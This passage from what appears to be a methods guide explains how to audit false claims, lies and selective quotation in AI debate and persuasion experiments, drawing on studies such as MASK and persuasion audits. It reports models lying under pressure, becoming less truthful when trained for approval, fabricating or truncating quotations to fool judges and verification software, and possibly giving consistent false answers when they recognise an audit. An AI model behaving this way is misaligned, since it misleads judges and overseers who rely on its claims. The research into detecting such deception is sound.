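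Even if the coders found no false claims in a sample of 100 correctly judged debates, up to about 3% of such debates, or 25 of the 840, could still contain one.

Calculating the rate of false claims separately for each side is also useful, because false claims by the debater on the correct side are more revealing than the other debater's, and a combined rate would hide them.

### What to count

Coders have to agree on a unit, the piece of text that gets one label, because the choice can change the result a lot. In the invented ship debate, three of the six statements are false. Three of the four turns contain a false statement, and so does the debate as a whole. The share of units labelled false is therefore 50% when coding by statement, 75% by turn and 100% by debate.

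Individual statements are usually the best unit to code, because an auditor can later combine their labels into a rate per debate but can't recover the labels from the rate. Coders may divide the text differently, though. One might treat "the engineer found fuel on the eighth day and told the captain" as one statement and another as two. If each coder labels their own list, nobody can tell whether they disagree about the facts or about how to divide the text. It is simpler for one person to divide all the transcripts first and give both coders the same list.

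In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, de Wynter and Yuan (2025) had five professional annotators copy out each argument in a debate word for word before scoring it. After a test round, they used the annotators' feedback to revise the instructions, replacing "premises" with "reasons" and adding rules for arguments that leave part of their reasoning unstated.

A debater can lower the percentage of false statements by padding a speech with trivial truths. Reporting the number of false claims per debate as well avoids this problem.

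### Hiding the verdict and the side

Coders who know that the judge was fooled will look for whatever fooled the judge. Khan and colleagues had to know the verdicts because they selected transcripts with wrong verdicts and read them alongside the judges' explanations. This was sensible for explaining the judges' errors, but it would bias a count of false claims.

Hiding the verdict from coders mostly means deleting the parts of the transcript that hint at it. In the 2023 experiment, for example, the judge's probabilities and comments between rounds show which way the judge was leaning, so coders should get a copy without them.

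The debaters' sides are harder to hide, because coders need the story to check statements, and anyone who has read it can usually work out the right answer. A coder who knows that one debater is defending a mutiny that never happened may read that debater's vague statements as lies and the other's as slips. One partial solution is to mix up statements from many debates, remove the speakers' names, and show each statement with only the relevant passage. A coder can then check a claim that the engineer found the fuel on the eighth day without knowing which debater made it.

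Hiding the speaker's side from coders will not always work, because some claims give it away. For example, a claim that the mate locked up the captain obviously comes from the mutiny side. Coders can guess the speaker's side as they code, and the auditor can check how often they are right. If they are right much more than half the time, any difference between the two sides deserves some suspicion.

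Coders should label misleading quotations in a separate pass, after they have finished labelling false claims. To tell whether a shortened quotation misleads, they need to know the question and what else the judge had read, and this knowledge could affect how they label false claims.

When debates involve both people and models, coders should not know which debaters are models. The annotators hired by de Wynter and Yuan did not find out that some debaters were language models until they had finished annotating.

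### Two coders and a measure of agreement

Having a second person code the same transcripts shows whether the labels depend on who assigns them. Neither the 2023 nor the 2024 error analysis includes a measure of how well two coders agreed, so readers cannot tell whether another team would have tagged the same debates for poor use of evidence.

The percentage of labels on which two coders agree is not enough, because it can be high by chance when false claims are rare. Suppose two coders label the same 100 statements and each marks ten as false, but only five of those ten are the same. They agree on 90% of the statements, but they would agree on 82% on average if each had marked ten at random (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9).

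Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If each coder had marked 50 statements as false and they had still agreed on 90%, kappa would be 0.80. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works for more than two coders. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance.

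This happens with real data too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Agreement in those four was above 85%, but alpha was below 0.45.

Low agreement often means the instructions are unclear. For one of the 14 tasks, Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook with clearer definitions, explicit rules for what to include and exclude, and guidance on mixed cases. Alpha among the three human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. An honesty codebook needs similarly clear definitions and rules for cases such as exaggeration and paraphrase, ideally revised after a trial on transcripts outside the main sample.

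Narrow questions may also help annotators agree. In de Wynter and Yuan's study, annotators had an average kappa of 0.86 on questions about individual arguments, such as whether the reasons given were relevant, but a kappa of 0.41 on who won the debate. Asking whether a passage contradicts a statement is probably more reliable than asking how honest a debater was.

The second coder doesn't need to read everything. For *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, a second expert labelled 100 of the 320 responses that the first had coded, without seeing the first expert's labels. Kappa was 0.58 overall, but it was 0.91 for whether the chatbot explicitly apologised and 0.54 for what it did with the disputed claim. An auditor should report agreement for each label, because a single average would not show this difference.

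Coders can discuss their disagreements afterwards, or a third coder can settle them, but the published figure should come from the labels they gave before talking. Some statements will stay ambiguous even after discussion. For these, Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a range, first counting every ambiguous text as negative and then every one as positive.

In the 1,000-debate example, suppose that coders are sure of a false claim in 25 of the 100 correctly judged debates and unsure about another 10. Among the wrong verdicts, they are sure about 50 and unsure about 20. The overall rate is then between 29% and 41%, before adding any margin for sampling. This range is less precise than the single figure of 34.8%, but it reflects the coders' uncertainty.

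### Several debates about one question

The margin of 8 points is correct only if the debates are independent, but experimenters reuse questions. Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements on 47 questions, about 20 per question. Michael and colleagues drew several questions from each story and held more than one debate on some questions, and they acknowledge that their main statistical tests don't account for this.

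Debaters are more likely to make false claims on some questions than on others. If the wrong answer has almost no support in the story, the debater defending it may have to invent something every time. An auditor then learns much less from five debates about that question than from five debates about different questions. The same applies to the tag for answers that are hard to show with quotes, because it describes the question more than the debate.

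A standard correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of debates per question and r is the correlation between debates on the same question. With 200 coded debates over 40 questions, m is 5. If r is 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1.8, and the 200 debates carry about as much information as 111 independent ones. The margin in the worked example grows from about 8 points to about 10.

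An auditor who doesn't know r can use a bootstrap instead. A program draws 40 questions at random from the 40, allowing repeats, and keeps all the coded debates for each question it draws. It then recalculates the weighted rate. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If several questions share a story, the program should draw whole stories rather than individual questions.

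### Language models as coders

Reading 200 debates twice takes a long time. Language models could do it faster, but early results were poor. De Wynter and Yuan collected 51 debates, some between a person and a model and some between two models, and asked GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 32B and Phi-3.5 to score them using the same criteria as the human annotators.

The models matched the human labels up to 81% of the time on some criteria, but none had an average kappa much above 0.3. They tended to overuse one label. They also rarely called a debate a draw. GPT-4o did so in 2% of debates, compared with 24% for people. On average, a model's choice of winner matched its own scores for the arguments 55% of the time, compared with 73% for people.

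de Wynter and Yuan conclude that the models did not understand the debates, which is a stronger claim than low agreement can support. On the question of who won, GPT-4o's kappa with the majority of the annotators was 0.49, slightly higher than the annotators' 0.41 with each other. A majority vote is easier to match than one person's opinion, but GPT-4o was clearly not hopeless at this. All four models are also old by now.

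*Debatable Intelligence* (2025) tested model judges on more than 600 debate speeches that many people had rated. The strongest models often ranked the speeches much as people did, but gave consistently lower scores. A model coder that was similarly too strict about false claims might still identify the more honest of two debate protocols while overestimating the rate of false claims in both.

Newer models do much better. Nakamura and colleagues gave their 14 tasks to 13 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the seven tasks where people agreed most, average alpha was 0.61 among the three human coders, and 0.47 to 0.64 between models and people for every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B. Models and people also had trouble with the same texts. On the more reliable tasks, models agreed with a human coder 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% of the time when they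 did not.

Part of the improvement over 2025 may come from an easier comparison. The human coders in this study were doctoral students who had no training on the tasks and never discussed difficult cases, and they agreed with each other far less than the professional annotators did in 2025. The tasks also only required coders to judge what a text says, such as whether it mentions taxes, while an honesty coder has to compare a statement with a long story.

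A model coder may make different mistakes from people even when it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, coders labeled what the chatbot did with the disputed claim. Kappa was 0.52 between the model and people, and 0.54 between the two people. Hard cases alone don't explain the model's disagreements, because when both people chose the same one of four labels, the model chose it only 44.9% of the time. Merging the four labels into "kept the claim" and "dropped the claim" raised this to 85.2%. An auditor should check the model on cases where people agree before trusting it with the rest.

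A model coder can still be useful if people correct for its errors. Suppose that a model codes all 1,000 debates in the worked example and finds false claims in 280. In the 200 debates that people also coded, the model flags 24 of the 100 correctly judged debates, compared with 30 flagged by people, and 49 of the 100 wrongly judged ones, compared with 60. The model's undercount is therefore 6 points in the first group and 11 in the second, or 0.84 × 6 + 0.16 × 11 = 6.8 points overall. Adding this to the model's 28% gives 34.8%, the same estimate as before.

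The correction makes the estimate more precise. If the model misses eight debates and wrongly flags two in the first group, and misses 14 and wrongly flags three in the second, the margin of error shrinks from about 8 points to about 5. Nakamura and colleagues use the same kind of correction to estimate how many texts are ambiguous.

The correction depends on the human coders not seeing the model's labels, since people who see the labels first may go along with them. In *Who Argues What?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled the people, organisations and other entities mentioned in political debates. Three experts then labelled 105 turns, sampled from all 44 debates, using only the raw transcripts and the instructions given to the model.

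## Checking whether debaters' claims are true

After choosing which debates to read, an auditor has to find the false claims in them. Even a short debate can contain dozens of checkable claims, so most auditors will want software to check most of them. The software makes mistakes, which can outnumber the false claims if debaters rarely say anything false.

### From a speech to a list of claims

Suppose the mutiny debater in the invented ship debate had described its made-up event at more length:

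> The mate was a hard man. He locked the captain in his cabin, and by nightfall he had taken the wheel. Some of the crew were uneasy about it. The mutiny ended the captain's command, so the ship turned back.

The auditor first splits the speech into pieces that each make one claim. Each claim has to make sense on its own, so the auditor then replaces words like "he" with what they refer to. Next, the auditor removes opinions, because nothing in the story could show them to be false, and also removes the debater's assigned answer. The auditor then checks the remaining claims.

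| Words in the speech | Claim with context restored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mate was a hard man | – | Dropped as opinion |
| He locked the captain in his cabin | The mate locked the captain in the captain's cabin | False |
| by nightfall he had taken the wheel | The mate had taken the ship's wheel by nightfall | Not in the story |
| Some of the crew were uneasy about it | Some of the crew disliked the mate taking control | Too vague to settle |
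| That was the end of the captain's command | The captain lost command of the ship | False |
| the ship turned back because of a mutiny | – | Dropped as the assigned answer |

Two of the four remaining claims (50%) are false. Mistakes in the early steps can change that figure. If the software wrongly identifies the "he" at the wheel as the captain, it will check a claim the debater never made.

The auditor then calculates the percentage of checkable claims that are false and the average number of false claims per debate across the whole experiment. For example, if ten hypothetical debates contain 200 checkable claims and 30 are false, 15% of the claims are false and there are three false claims per debate. A debater who talks more can raise the average without changing the percentage.

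### What to check a claim against

In a debate about a story, an auditor can settle most questions by checking the text. If a debater claims that the mate took the wheel, but the mate never touches the wheel in the text, the claim is almost certainly invented. The auditor should still count claims that the story contradicts separately from claims that it doesn't mention.

Some published examples don't distinguish claims that contradict a source from claims the source doesn't support. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to write sales pitches and social media posts that a simulated audience would prefer. One trained model wrote that a bombing had killed 80 people when the news article reported at least 78 deaths. El and Zou call this disinformation, but "at least 78" is compatible with 80. Another pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't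 mention silicone. Both statements are unsupported, which is a serious fault, but neither contradicts its source.

In a debate about a mathematics or coding problem, the auditor has a correct solution. The auditor can use it to show that the final answer is wrong, but it may not help with checking an individual step, because a debater can take a different valid route. The auditor may then have to work through that step or run the code.

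Claims in debates about the real world have to be checked against the web, which is harder than checking them against a story. A search may turn up nothing about a true but obscure statistic, so failing to find support for a claim is much weaker evidence that the debater invented it than it would be in a debate about a story. Web pages also repeat each other's mistakes, and facts change. An auditor should save the pages the checker used, with the date, so that someone else can repeat the check.

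### Automated checkers and their mistakes

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, checked 466,769 claims that language models made while trying to change people's political opinions. GPT-4o listed the checkable claims in each message. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), with a short justification and links. Claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate.

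To test the software, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers to score 198 messages. The software's accuracy scores correlated at 0.84 with the average of the fact-checkers' scores, and its counts of the claims in each message correlated at 0.87 with the average of theirs.

Those figures are encouraging, but a correlation doesn't show how many true claims the software marks as false. A checker that scored every message 20 points too low would have a perfect correlation and still put many true claims under the threshold of 50. The test was also easier than normal use, because the researchers chose messages with average accuracy spread evenly from 0 to 100. In ordinary conversations most claims were accurate, so there were fewer obvious failures to spot. All 198 messages also came from one model.

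An auditor needs two other numbers: the checker's sensitivity, which is the share of false claims it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of true claims it passes. In El and Zou's small test, the checker, also GPT-4o, flagged eight of ten sales pitches that people considered misrepresentation (80% sensitivity) and none of ten that people considered honest (100% specificity). With only ten honest pitches, though, the true specificity could still be about 70%.

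Claims are harder to check when the text doesn't state the answer outright. In the ship story, a checker has to infer that the captain kept his command from his standing on the bridge and writing the decision in the log. A checker that looks only for a matching sentence may report that the story doesn't address the question. False implications are even harder to catch because the false part is not in the words, so a claim checker will pass the mutiny debater's cut quotation.

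Vague wording also makes claims hard to check. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used a model to decide which position an answer takes on a factual question, and gave it a strict rule that "some people say" takes no position while "all scientific evidence indicates" does. When they labelled 150 examples by hand, their final results agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. This kind of rule makes the labels more consistent, but it lets debaters hedge to avoid having their claims checked, so the number of claims too vague to check also belongs in the results.

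GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes. But debaters have also improved, and an error rate measured on one kind of text may not hold for another, so it is safest to measure sensitivity and specificity on claims from the debates under study.

### Correcting for an imperfect checker

In an invented example, an auditor compares two debate protocols, A and B, using a checker with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The checker flags 20% of claims under A and 12% under B, so A looks somewhat worse.

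The flags include true claims that the checker got wrong, and miss some false ones:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives a formula that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A, this is (0.20 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.70, or 14.3%. For B, it is 0.02 / 0.70, or 2.9%. Debaters under A make false claims five times as often, although the checker flags their claims less than twice as often.

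Out of 1,000 claims under B, about 29 are false. The checker flags 23 of them, but it also flags 97 of the 971 true claims. About four in five flags under B are therefore mistakes, and anyone who quoted a few flagged claims as examples of dishonesty would probably be accusing the debater falsely.

The fivefold ratio is fragile, however, because it depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | True rate under A | True rate under B | Difference | Ratio |
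|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 11.8% | 0% | 11.8 points | – |
| 90% | 14.3% | 2.9% | 11.4 points | 5 |
| 92% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 11.1 points | 3 |

The difference in percentage points barely changes, so it is the better main figure to report. Reporting the ratio requires a very precise estimate of the specificity. Testing the checker on 200 true claims would estimate the specificity to within about 4 points either way, and narrowing that to 2 points would take almost 900 claims. If the formula gives a negative rate, the specificity is probably higher on these transcripts than it was in the test.

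The formula applies when the error rates come from a separate test. An auditor who has human labels for a random sample of the same transcripts can instead use the simpler correction from the 1,000-debate example.

### When the checker errs more on one side

The calculation for A and B assumed that the checker was equally good under both protocols. That assumption is riskier when the auditor compares the two sides of a debate. Knowing the right answer may bias a checker against claims that support the wrong one. The debater on the wrong side may also rely more on interpretation, which is harder to check than a quotation.

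Suppose 10% of each side's claims are false, and the checker flags 80% of those false claims. It also wrongly flags 5% of true claims from the correct side and 15% from the wrong side. In total, it will flag 12.5% of the correct side's claims and 21.5% of the wrong side's, so the wrong side will look much less honest even though both sides make false claims at the same rate.

Correcting both figures with the average specificity of 90% gives estimates of 3.6% for the correct side and 16.4% for the wrong side, which widens the spurious gap from 9 points to nearly 13. Both estimates return to 10% only when each side's figure is corrected with that side's own specificity. An auditor who plans to compare sides therefore has to test the checker on each side separately, which roughly doubles the amount of human labelling.

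### Separating lies from mistakes

To separate lies from mistakes, the auditor needs evidence of what the debater believed. The auditor can look for it by asking the same model the same question in a setting where it has no reason to lie. Asking during the debate is unlikely to help, because the debater is trying to win.

Ren and colleagues built the MASK benchmark around this idea. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. One prompt puts the model in a situation where a false answer would be useful, such as writing a press statement for an organisation with something to hide. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a statement made under pressure that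 contradicts this belief counts as a lie. If the answers are inconsistent, MASK treats the model as having no belief about the fact, so nothing it says can count as a lie.

Since the comparison is with the model's own answers, a model that is wrong about a fact and repeats its error under pressure counts as honest but inaccurate. In early 2025, the ten well-known models the researchers highlighted, all now long out of date, lied in between 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate but also lied more often. An auditor who counted only false claims could easily mistake a more knowledgeable model for a more honest one.

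The same method works for debates. For each false claim, the auditor gives the debater's model the story and asks it a neutral question, without assigning it a side. For the locked cabin, the question could be "Where was the captain that night?" MASK skips this step when the prompt contains the facts, but debates need it because a debater can misread a long story. Suppose debaters make 60 false claims (again an invented number). When asked neutrally, the model consistently gives the right answer for 33, repeats the falsehood for 15, and is inconsistent about 12. The 33 are probably lies and the 15 are probably mistakes. The other 12 may be bluffs.

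A claim that contradicts what the model says when asked neutrally is only probably a lie, because a debater can know a fact and still get it wrong by accident. The leak debater in the ship debate said the engineer found the fuel on the eighth day. If the same model consistently says "the ninth" when asked neutrally, the error would count as a lie under the MASK method, even though it didn't help the debater's case. MASK avoids most such cases because its prompts give the model an incentive to lie about the fact being tested. In a debate, the auditor can estimate how often slips occur by counting errors in details that help neither side. If debaters get 2% of those details wrong, then a similar share of the claims that help their case are probably slips too.

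Another, more basic objection to treating these answers as beliefs is that language models may not have beliefs. Ren and colleagues acknowledge the dispute and sidestep it by defining a belief as an answer that stays consistent across related questions. They point out that larger models pass their consistency checks more often, and cite research showing that models store facts internally and reuse them in different contexts. Their definition seems good enough for an audit, which needs to establish whether the model could have produced the right answer but gave a false one when it had a side to defend. That question makes sense even if models don't have beliefs in the ordinary sense.

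A more practical worry is that the neutral answer also comes from the same model. A model that always gives the same false answer, because its developers trained it to or because it recognises the audit, would be classed as honest but mistaken. To check their method, Ren and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether its earlier answer had been true. Its replies matched the benchmark's labels in 83.6% of the clear cases. But this check also relies on the model's own statements, so it can't rule out a false answer that the model gives every time.

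Context can also change what a model believes. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts claiming that "new evidence suggests" something, because a model might reasonably accept the evidence. Debate transcripts are full of such claims. After reading two rounds of argument that a mutiny took place, a debater may be less sure what happened than it was at the start. The auditor can repeat the neutral question with the transcript so far included, and treat a claim as a clear lie only if the model's answers with and without the transcript both contradict it. The auditor will still learn little about intent. MASK doesn't test separately for intent to mislead, and as Smith and colleagues argued, a model playing a part may not have that intent.

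One debate is also a small sample of a model's behavior. When Ren and colleagues ran each pressure prompt ten times, GPT-4o lied at least once in 63% of examples, compared with 44.5% on a single run. An auditor studying a debater's tendency to lie should run the same debate several times.

### What audits of persuasive AI found

The largest audits of false claims come from research on persuasion, where a model talks to people and has no opponent. Hackenburg and colleagues ran experiments with 76,977 British adults. Most of them discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models that was trying to persuade them, and stated their opinion before and after. The researchers assigned models, prompts and training methods at random.

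The checker rated 81% of claims as accurate. The most persuasive models tended to be less accurate, as did models given the most persuasive prompt, which told them to use plenty of facts and evidence. With that prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. That version changed people's opinions by 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

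Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which replies would be most persuasive, and used it to choose each reply from at least twelve candidates. With open-weight Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points and hardly changed persuasion.

In the 500 conversations that the researchers predicted would be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% in an average conversation. That rate is less than double, but each of those conversations included about seven times as many inaccurate claims (about 6.6, compared with about 0.9) because they also contained more checkable claims (22.1, compared with 5.6).

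The models seem to have persuaded people by making many factual claims, getting more of them wrong as they did so. The inaccuracies themselves may not have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to use fabricated information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Conditions with more inaccurate claims were also no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

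Checker error could make the published gap between prompts too small or too large. With the invented error rates from earlier (80% sensitivity and 90% specificity), GPT-4o's real rates of inaccurate claims would be 40% with the information prompt and 17% with the others, a wider gap than the published one. But a prompt that asks for evidence may produce more obscure statistics, which a web search is more likely to miss, so the checker could mark more accurate claims as inaccurate. This would explain the whole gap only if specificity fell from 90% to about 71% with the information prompt. A drop that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the gap.

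El and Zou's models competed for an audience. Two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o-mini played 20 people with different personalities, who read two messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained each model on the winning messages, either alone or together with the audience's comments. The prompts told the models to stay truthful. Afterwards GPT-4o compared each new message with the product description, biography or article, and flagged the following shares as misrepresentation or disinformation:

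| | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

El and Zou report these results mainly as relative increases, which sound much bigger than the absolute changes. Their "14.0% rise in deceptive marketing" is Llama's change from 2.28% to 2.60%, or about three more pitches out of 1,024. The 188.6% rise in social media disinformation is Qwen's change from about 17 posts to 49, while Llama's disinformation on social media fell. In a rough test that treats the messages before and after training as independent samples, only Qwen's two increases on social media are well beyond chance.

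The checker's possible errors make the lowest rates even less certain. If it wrongly flagged one honest pitch in 200, those mistakes would be over half of the 0.91% it flagged before Qwen's training, and a test on ten honest pitches is too small to detect such an error rate. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age and income. On average, misrepresentation in sales still rose, by 18%, but disinformation in elections didn't change. Their results support the idea that training on an audience's approval can make a model less truthful, but not that it does so consistently.

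### How an opponent could change the results

These audits are relevant to debate because a debater also tries to persuade someone who can't easily check what it says. But nobody replied to the models in either study. Even in El and Zou's experiment, where two messages competed, neither writer could point out what the other had made up. An opponent who has read the story can do that, which should make false claims less likely to succeed, provided the judge believes the right debater. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive models helped judges in debates but misled them in consultancies. This suggests that the opponent matters, but it doesn't show whether the debaters' claims became more truthful.

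The format matters too. Hackenburg and colleagues' models persuaded people mostly by making more claims, and had up to ten turns to do so. Debaters usually have a word limit, which leaves much less room to overwhelm a judge with facts. Judges in a debate also look for a correct answer, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their opinions on issues that often have no correct answer.

Debaters could be less truthful than these audits suggest, because a model arguing for a tax policy can usually find true evidence for its view, while a debater assigned a wrong answer often can't.

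Researchers can directly test whether having an opponent changes how many false claims a model makes by having the same model argue about the same questions with and without one, and counting the false claims in each case. At least one team already has transcripts that would allow this comparison.

### Debates about COVID-19 and climate change

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue about 121 claims about COVID-19, including one about whether pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. Experts had already used scientific papers to establish whether each claim was true. In debates, two copies of GPT-4o took opposite sides for three rounds, and the researchers compared debate with consultancy. The judges were Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half sceptical of vaccines and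 masks.

Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. The researchers also ran debates on claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

These figures all describe verdicts. The expert labels cover only the claim under debate, and the paper reports no check of the statements debaters made to support their side. The closest it comes is an analysis of persuasion strategies, in which GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rated how much each argument relied on tactics such as encouraging critical thinking or telling stories. The most common tactic was "conflicting evidence", meaning facts or data that contradict the other side. It appeared in 67% of debates, and in 43% to 56% of consultancies depending on the judge's views and whether the consultant was right.

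Rahman and colleagues conclude that debaters relied on evidence more than on emotion, and suggest that debate encourages sound reasoning. But a fabricated statistic would also fall into their category of conflicting evidence. The categories come from research on talking people out of conspiracy theories, where the evidence against the other person's view is generally true, whereas in these debates one side always presented evidence against the truth.

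There are good reasons to expect false claims in the transcripts. To make the debates realistic, the researchers gave the debaters misinformation websites to cite as well as reliable ones. They told the debaters in the prompt that winning was "the primary objective, not absolute honesty", though they also warned of deductions for misrepresented evidence. The judges had no access to the sources, so they would have had difficulty knowing when to make those deductions.

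Checking citations would not be enough for an audit, because a debater could quote a misinformation site faithfully and still make a false claim. GPT-4o had also expanded the short search results into longer passages before the debaters saw them. The researchers say they took care to keep these passages accurate, but a debater could repeat any error that remained in good faith. An auditor would need both the passage the debater saw and the original page to tell who made the mistake.

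Checking every statement could still miss what misled a judge. In one consultancy that the paper prints in full, the consultant had to argue against the true claim that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the virus. It acknowledged a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou where this may have happened, but objected that such cases "do not establish air conditioning as a primary transmission route". That may well be true, but the claim wasn't about a primary route. The consultant also said that poor ventilation was the bigger risk and that studies had found traces of the virus in ventilation systems without linking them to infections. A web search might support nearly all of this, yet the judge went from 75% confidence in the right answer to 100% confidence in the wrong one.

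## Measuring selective quotation and withheld evidence

To measure selective quotation, an auditor has to find out what the judge didn't see and whether it would have mattered. Neither a claim checker nor software that matches quotations to the source can catch it.

### What a word-for-word match establishes

In Khan and colleagues' tool for verifying quotations, debaters put quotations between tags, and a program converted the quotation and the story to lower case, removed the punctuation from both, and checked whether the quotation appeared in the story. The program did not check untagged quotations.

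A match proves that the words appear in the story in that order, but doesn't show who says them or whether they are true. If a sailor in a story wrongly shouts that the mate has taken the ship, a debater can quote him and get a verified mark. Since the program ignores punctuation, it would also pass a character's question that a debater presents as a statement.

In the invented ship debate, the mutiny debater's line "The crew refused the captain's order to go on" is a close paraphrase, though the table for that debate counts it as genuine. The story says "The captain ordered the crew to go on, but they refused until he had seen the leaking tank", so software that checks for exact matches would reject the line. The debater could get past the software by quoting the story's sentence only up to "refused", which would mislead the judge just as much.

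Most recent models can quote exactly when asked. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 medical questions from clinical guidelines and attach an exact quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 quoted exactly for 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of its claims. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. In nearly all other cases, the quotation supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%, so the guidelines supported most of its claims, often with text it hadn't quoted.

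These models had no side to defend, so incomplete quotation is not in itself a sign of dishonesty. Models also don't always quote exactly. *Reading Is Not Leaking*, a study of what readers can infer from people's public posts, tested four language models and found that 1–30% of the answers they backed with quotations included a quotation that was not word for word.

Zhang and colleagues' test compares a quotation with the claim it accompanies. The first eleven words of the sentence about the crew would pass this test too, because they fully support the claim that the crew refused an order. An auditor of debates also has to compare the quotation with the text around it.

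### A game with no false evidence

Irving and colleagues' 2018 paper describes a digit-recognition game in which one player defends the right label for a handwritten digit and the other defends a wrong one. The players can choose which pixels to reveal but cannot alter them, so the game shows the effect of selection alone.

The judge was a program already trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels. It picked whichever of the two labels fitted the revealed pixels better. Both players chose their pixels by simulating thousands of continuations of the game against this judge, so the liar was good at finding misleading ones. The honest player got credit for an image only if it beat all nine possible lies about it.

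| Pixels | Judge accuracy with random pixels | Debate, liar commits to a label | Debate, liar does not commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |
| Six | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |

In the version without commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit. Committing to one digit made lying much harder because the liar had to make that digit fit all the evidence. Debaters with assigned answers have already committed to a conclusion, but they can still change the account they give to support it. An auditor should watch for such changes, as when a debater discussing the mutiny blames the mate in one round and the crew in the next.

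Even after committing to a label, the liar won on 11.1% of images when six pixels were revealed and 14.8% when four were, without any false evidence. Most of the successful lies involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, it was easy to pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. An honest player could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank pixel where the 8 would have had a line, but the rules didn't allow it.

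Debaters have the same difficulty when the truth is that something never happened. The ship story has no line saying there wasn't a mutiny, so the debater arguing for the leak has to find lines that would be unlikely if there had been a mutiny, such as the one about the captain standing on the bridge until dawn.

### How much debaters quote

Debaters who write freely can also invent quotations. When Khan and colleagues compared debaters built on the same model, the more persuasive ones used more verified quotations. Stronger debaters also tended to use longer quotations, while weaker debaters repeated and invented quotations more often. The researchers counted a quotation as fake if it had more than seven words and no overlap with the story's wording. This rule detects only long quotations that are entirely invented, so it would miss a real sentence with the word "not" removed or a made-up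 quotation of five words.

The stronger debaters' accuracy doesn't show that they were more honest. The model that picked their most persuasive drafts could see which quotations were marked as verified. This process favours exact quotations but gives debaters no reason to quote fairly, because the marks don't show what a quotation leaves out. The marks probably mattered to the human judges too, since 81% of the 16 surveyed said they relied mostly on quotations.

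In both debates and consultancies, a GPT-4-Turbo judge became less accurate when Khan and colleagues removed quotations, but more accurate when they removed the arguments and left only quotations. On these stories, then, debaters arguing for the wrong answer misled the judge less by choosing quotations than by writing freely, which fits the digit game. The researchers still allowed arguments in their main experiment because people find them more natural to read.

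Michael and colleagues measured how much new text debaters quoted in each round, out of a limit of 500 characters for both debaters together or for one consultant:

| | New quoted characters per round | Share of quoted text that was repeated | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 362 | 3% | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 402 | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 127 | 35% | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 169 | 26% | 80% |

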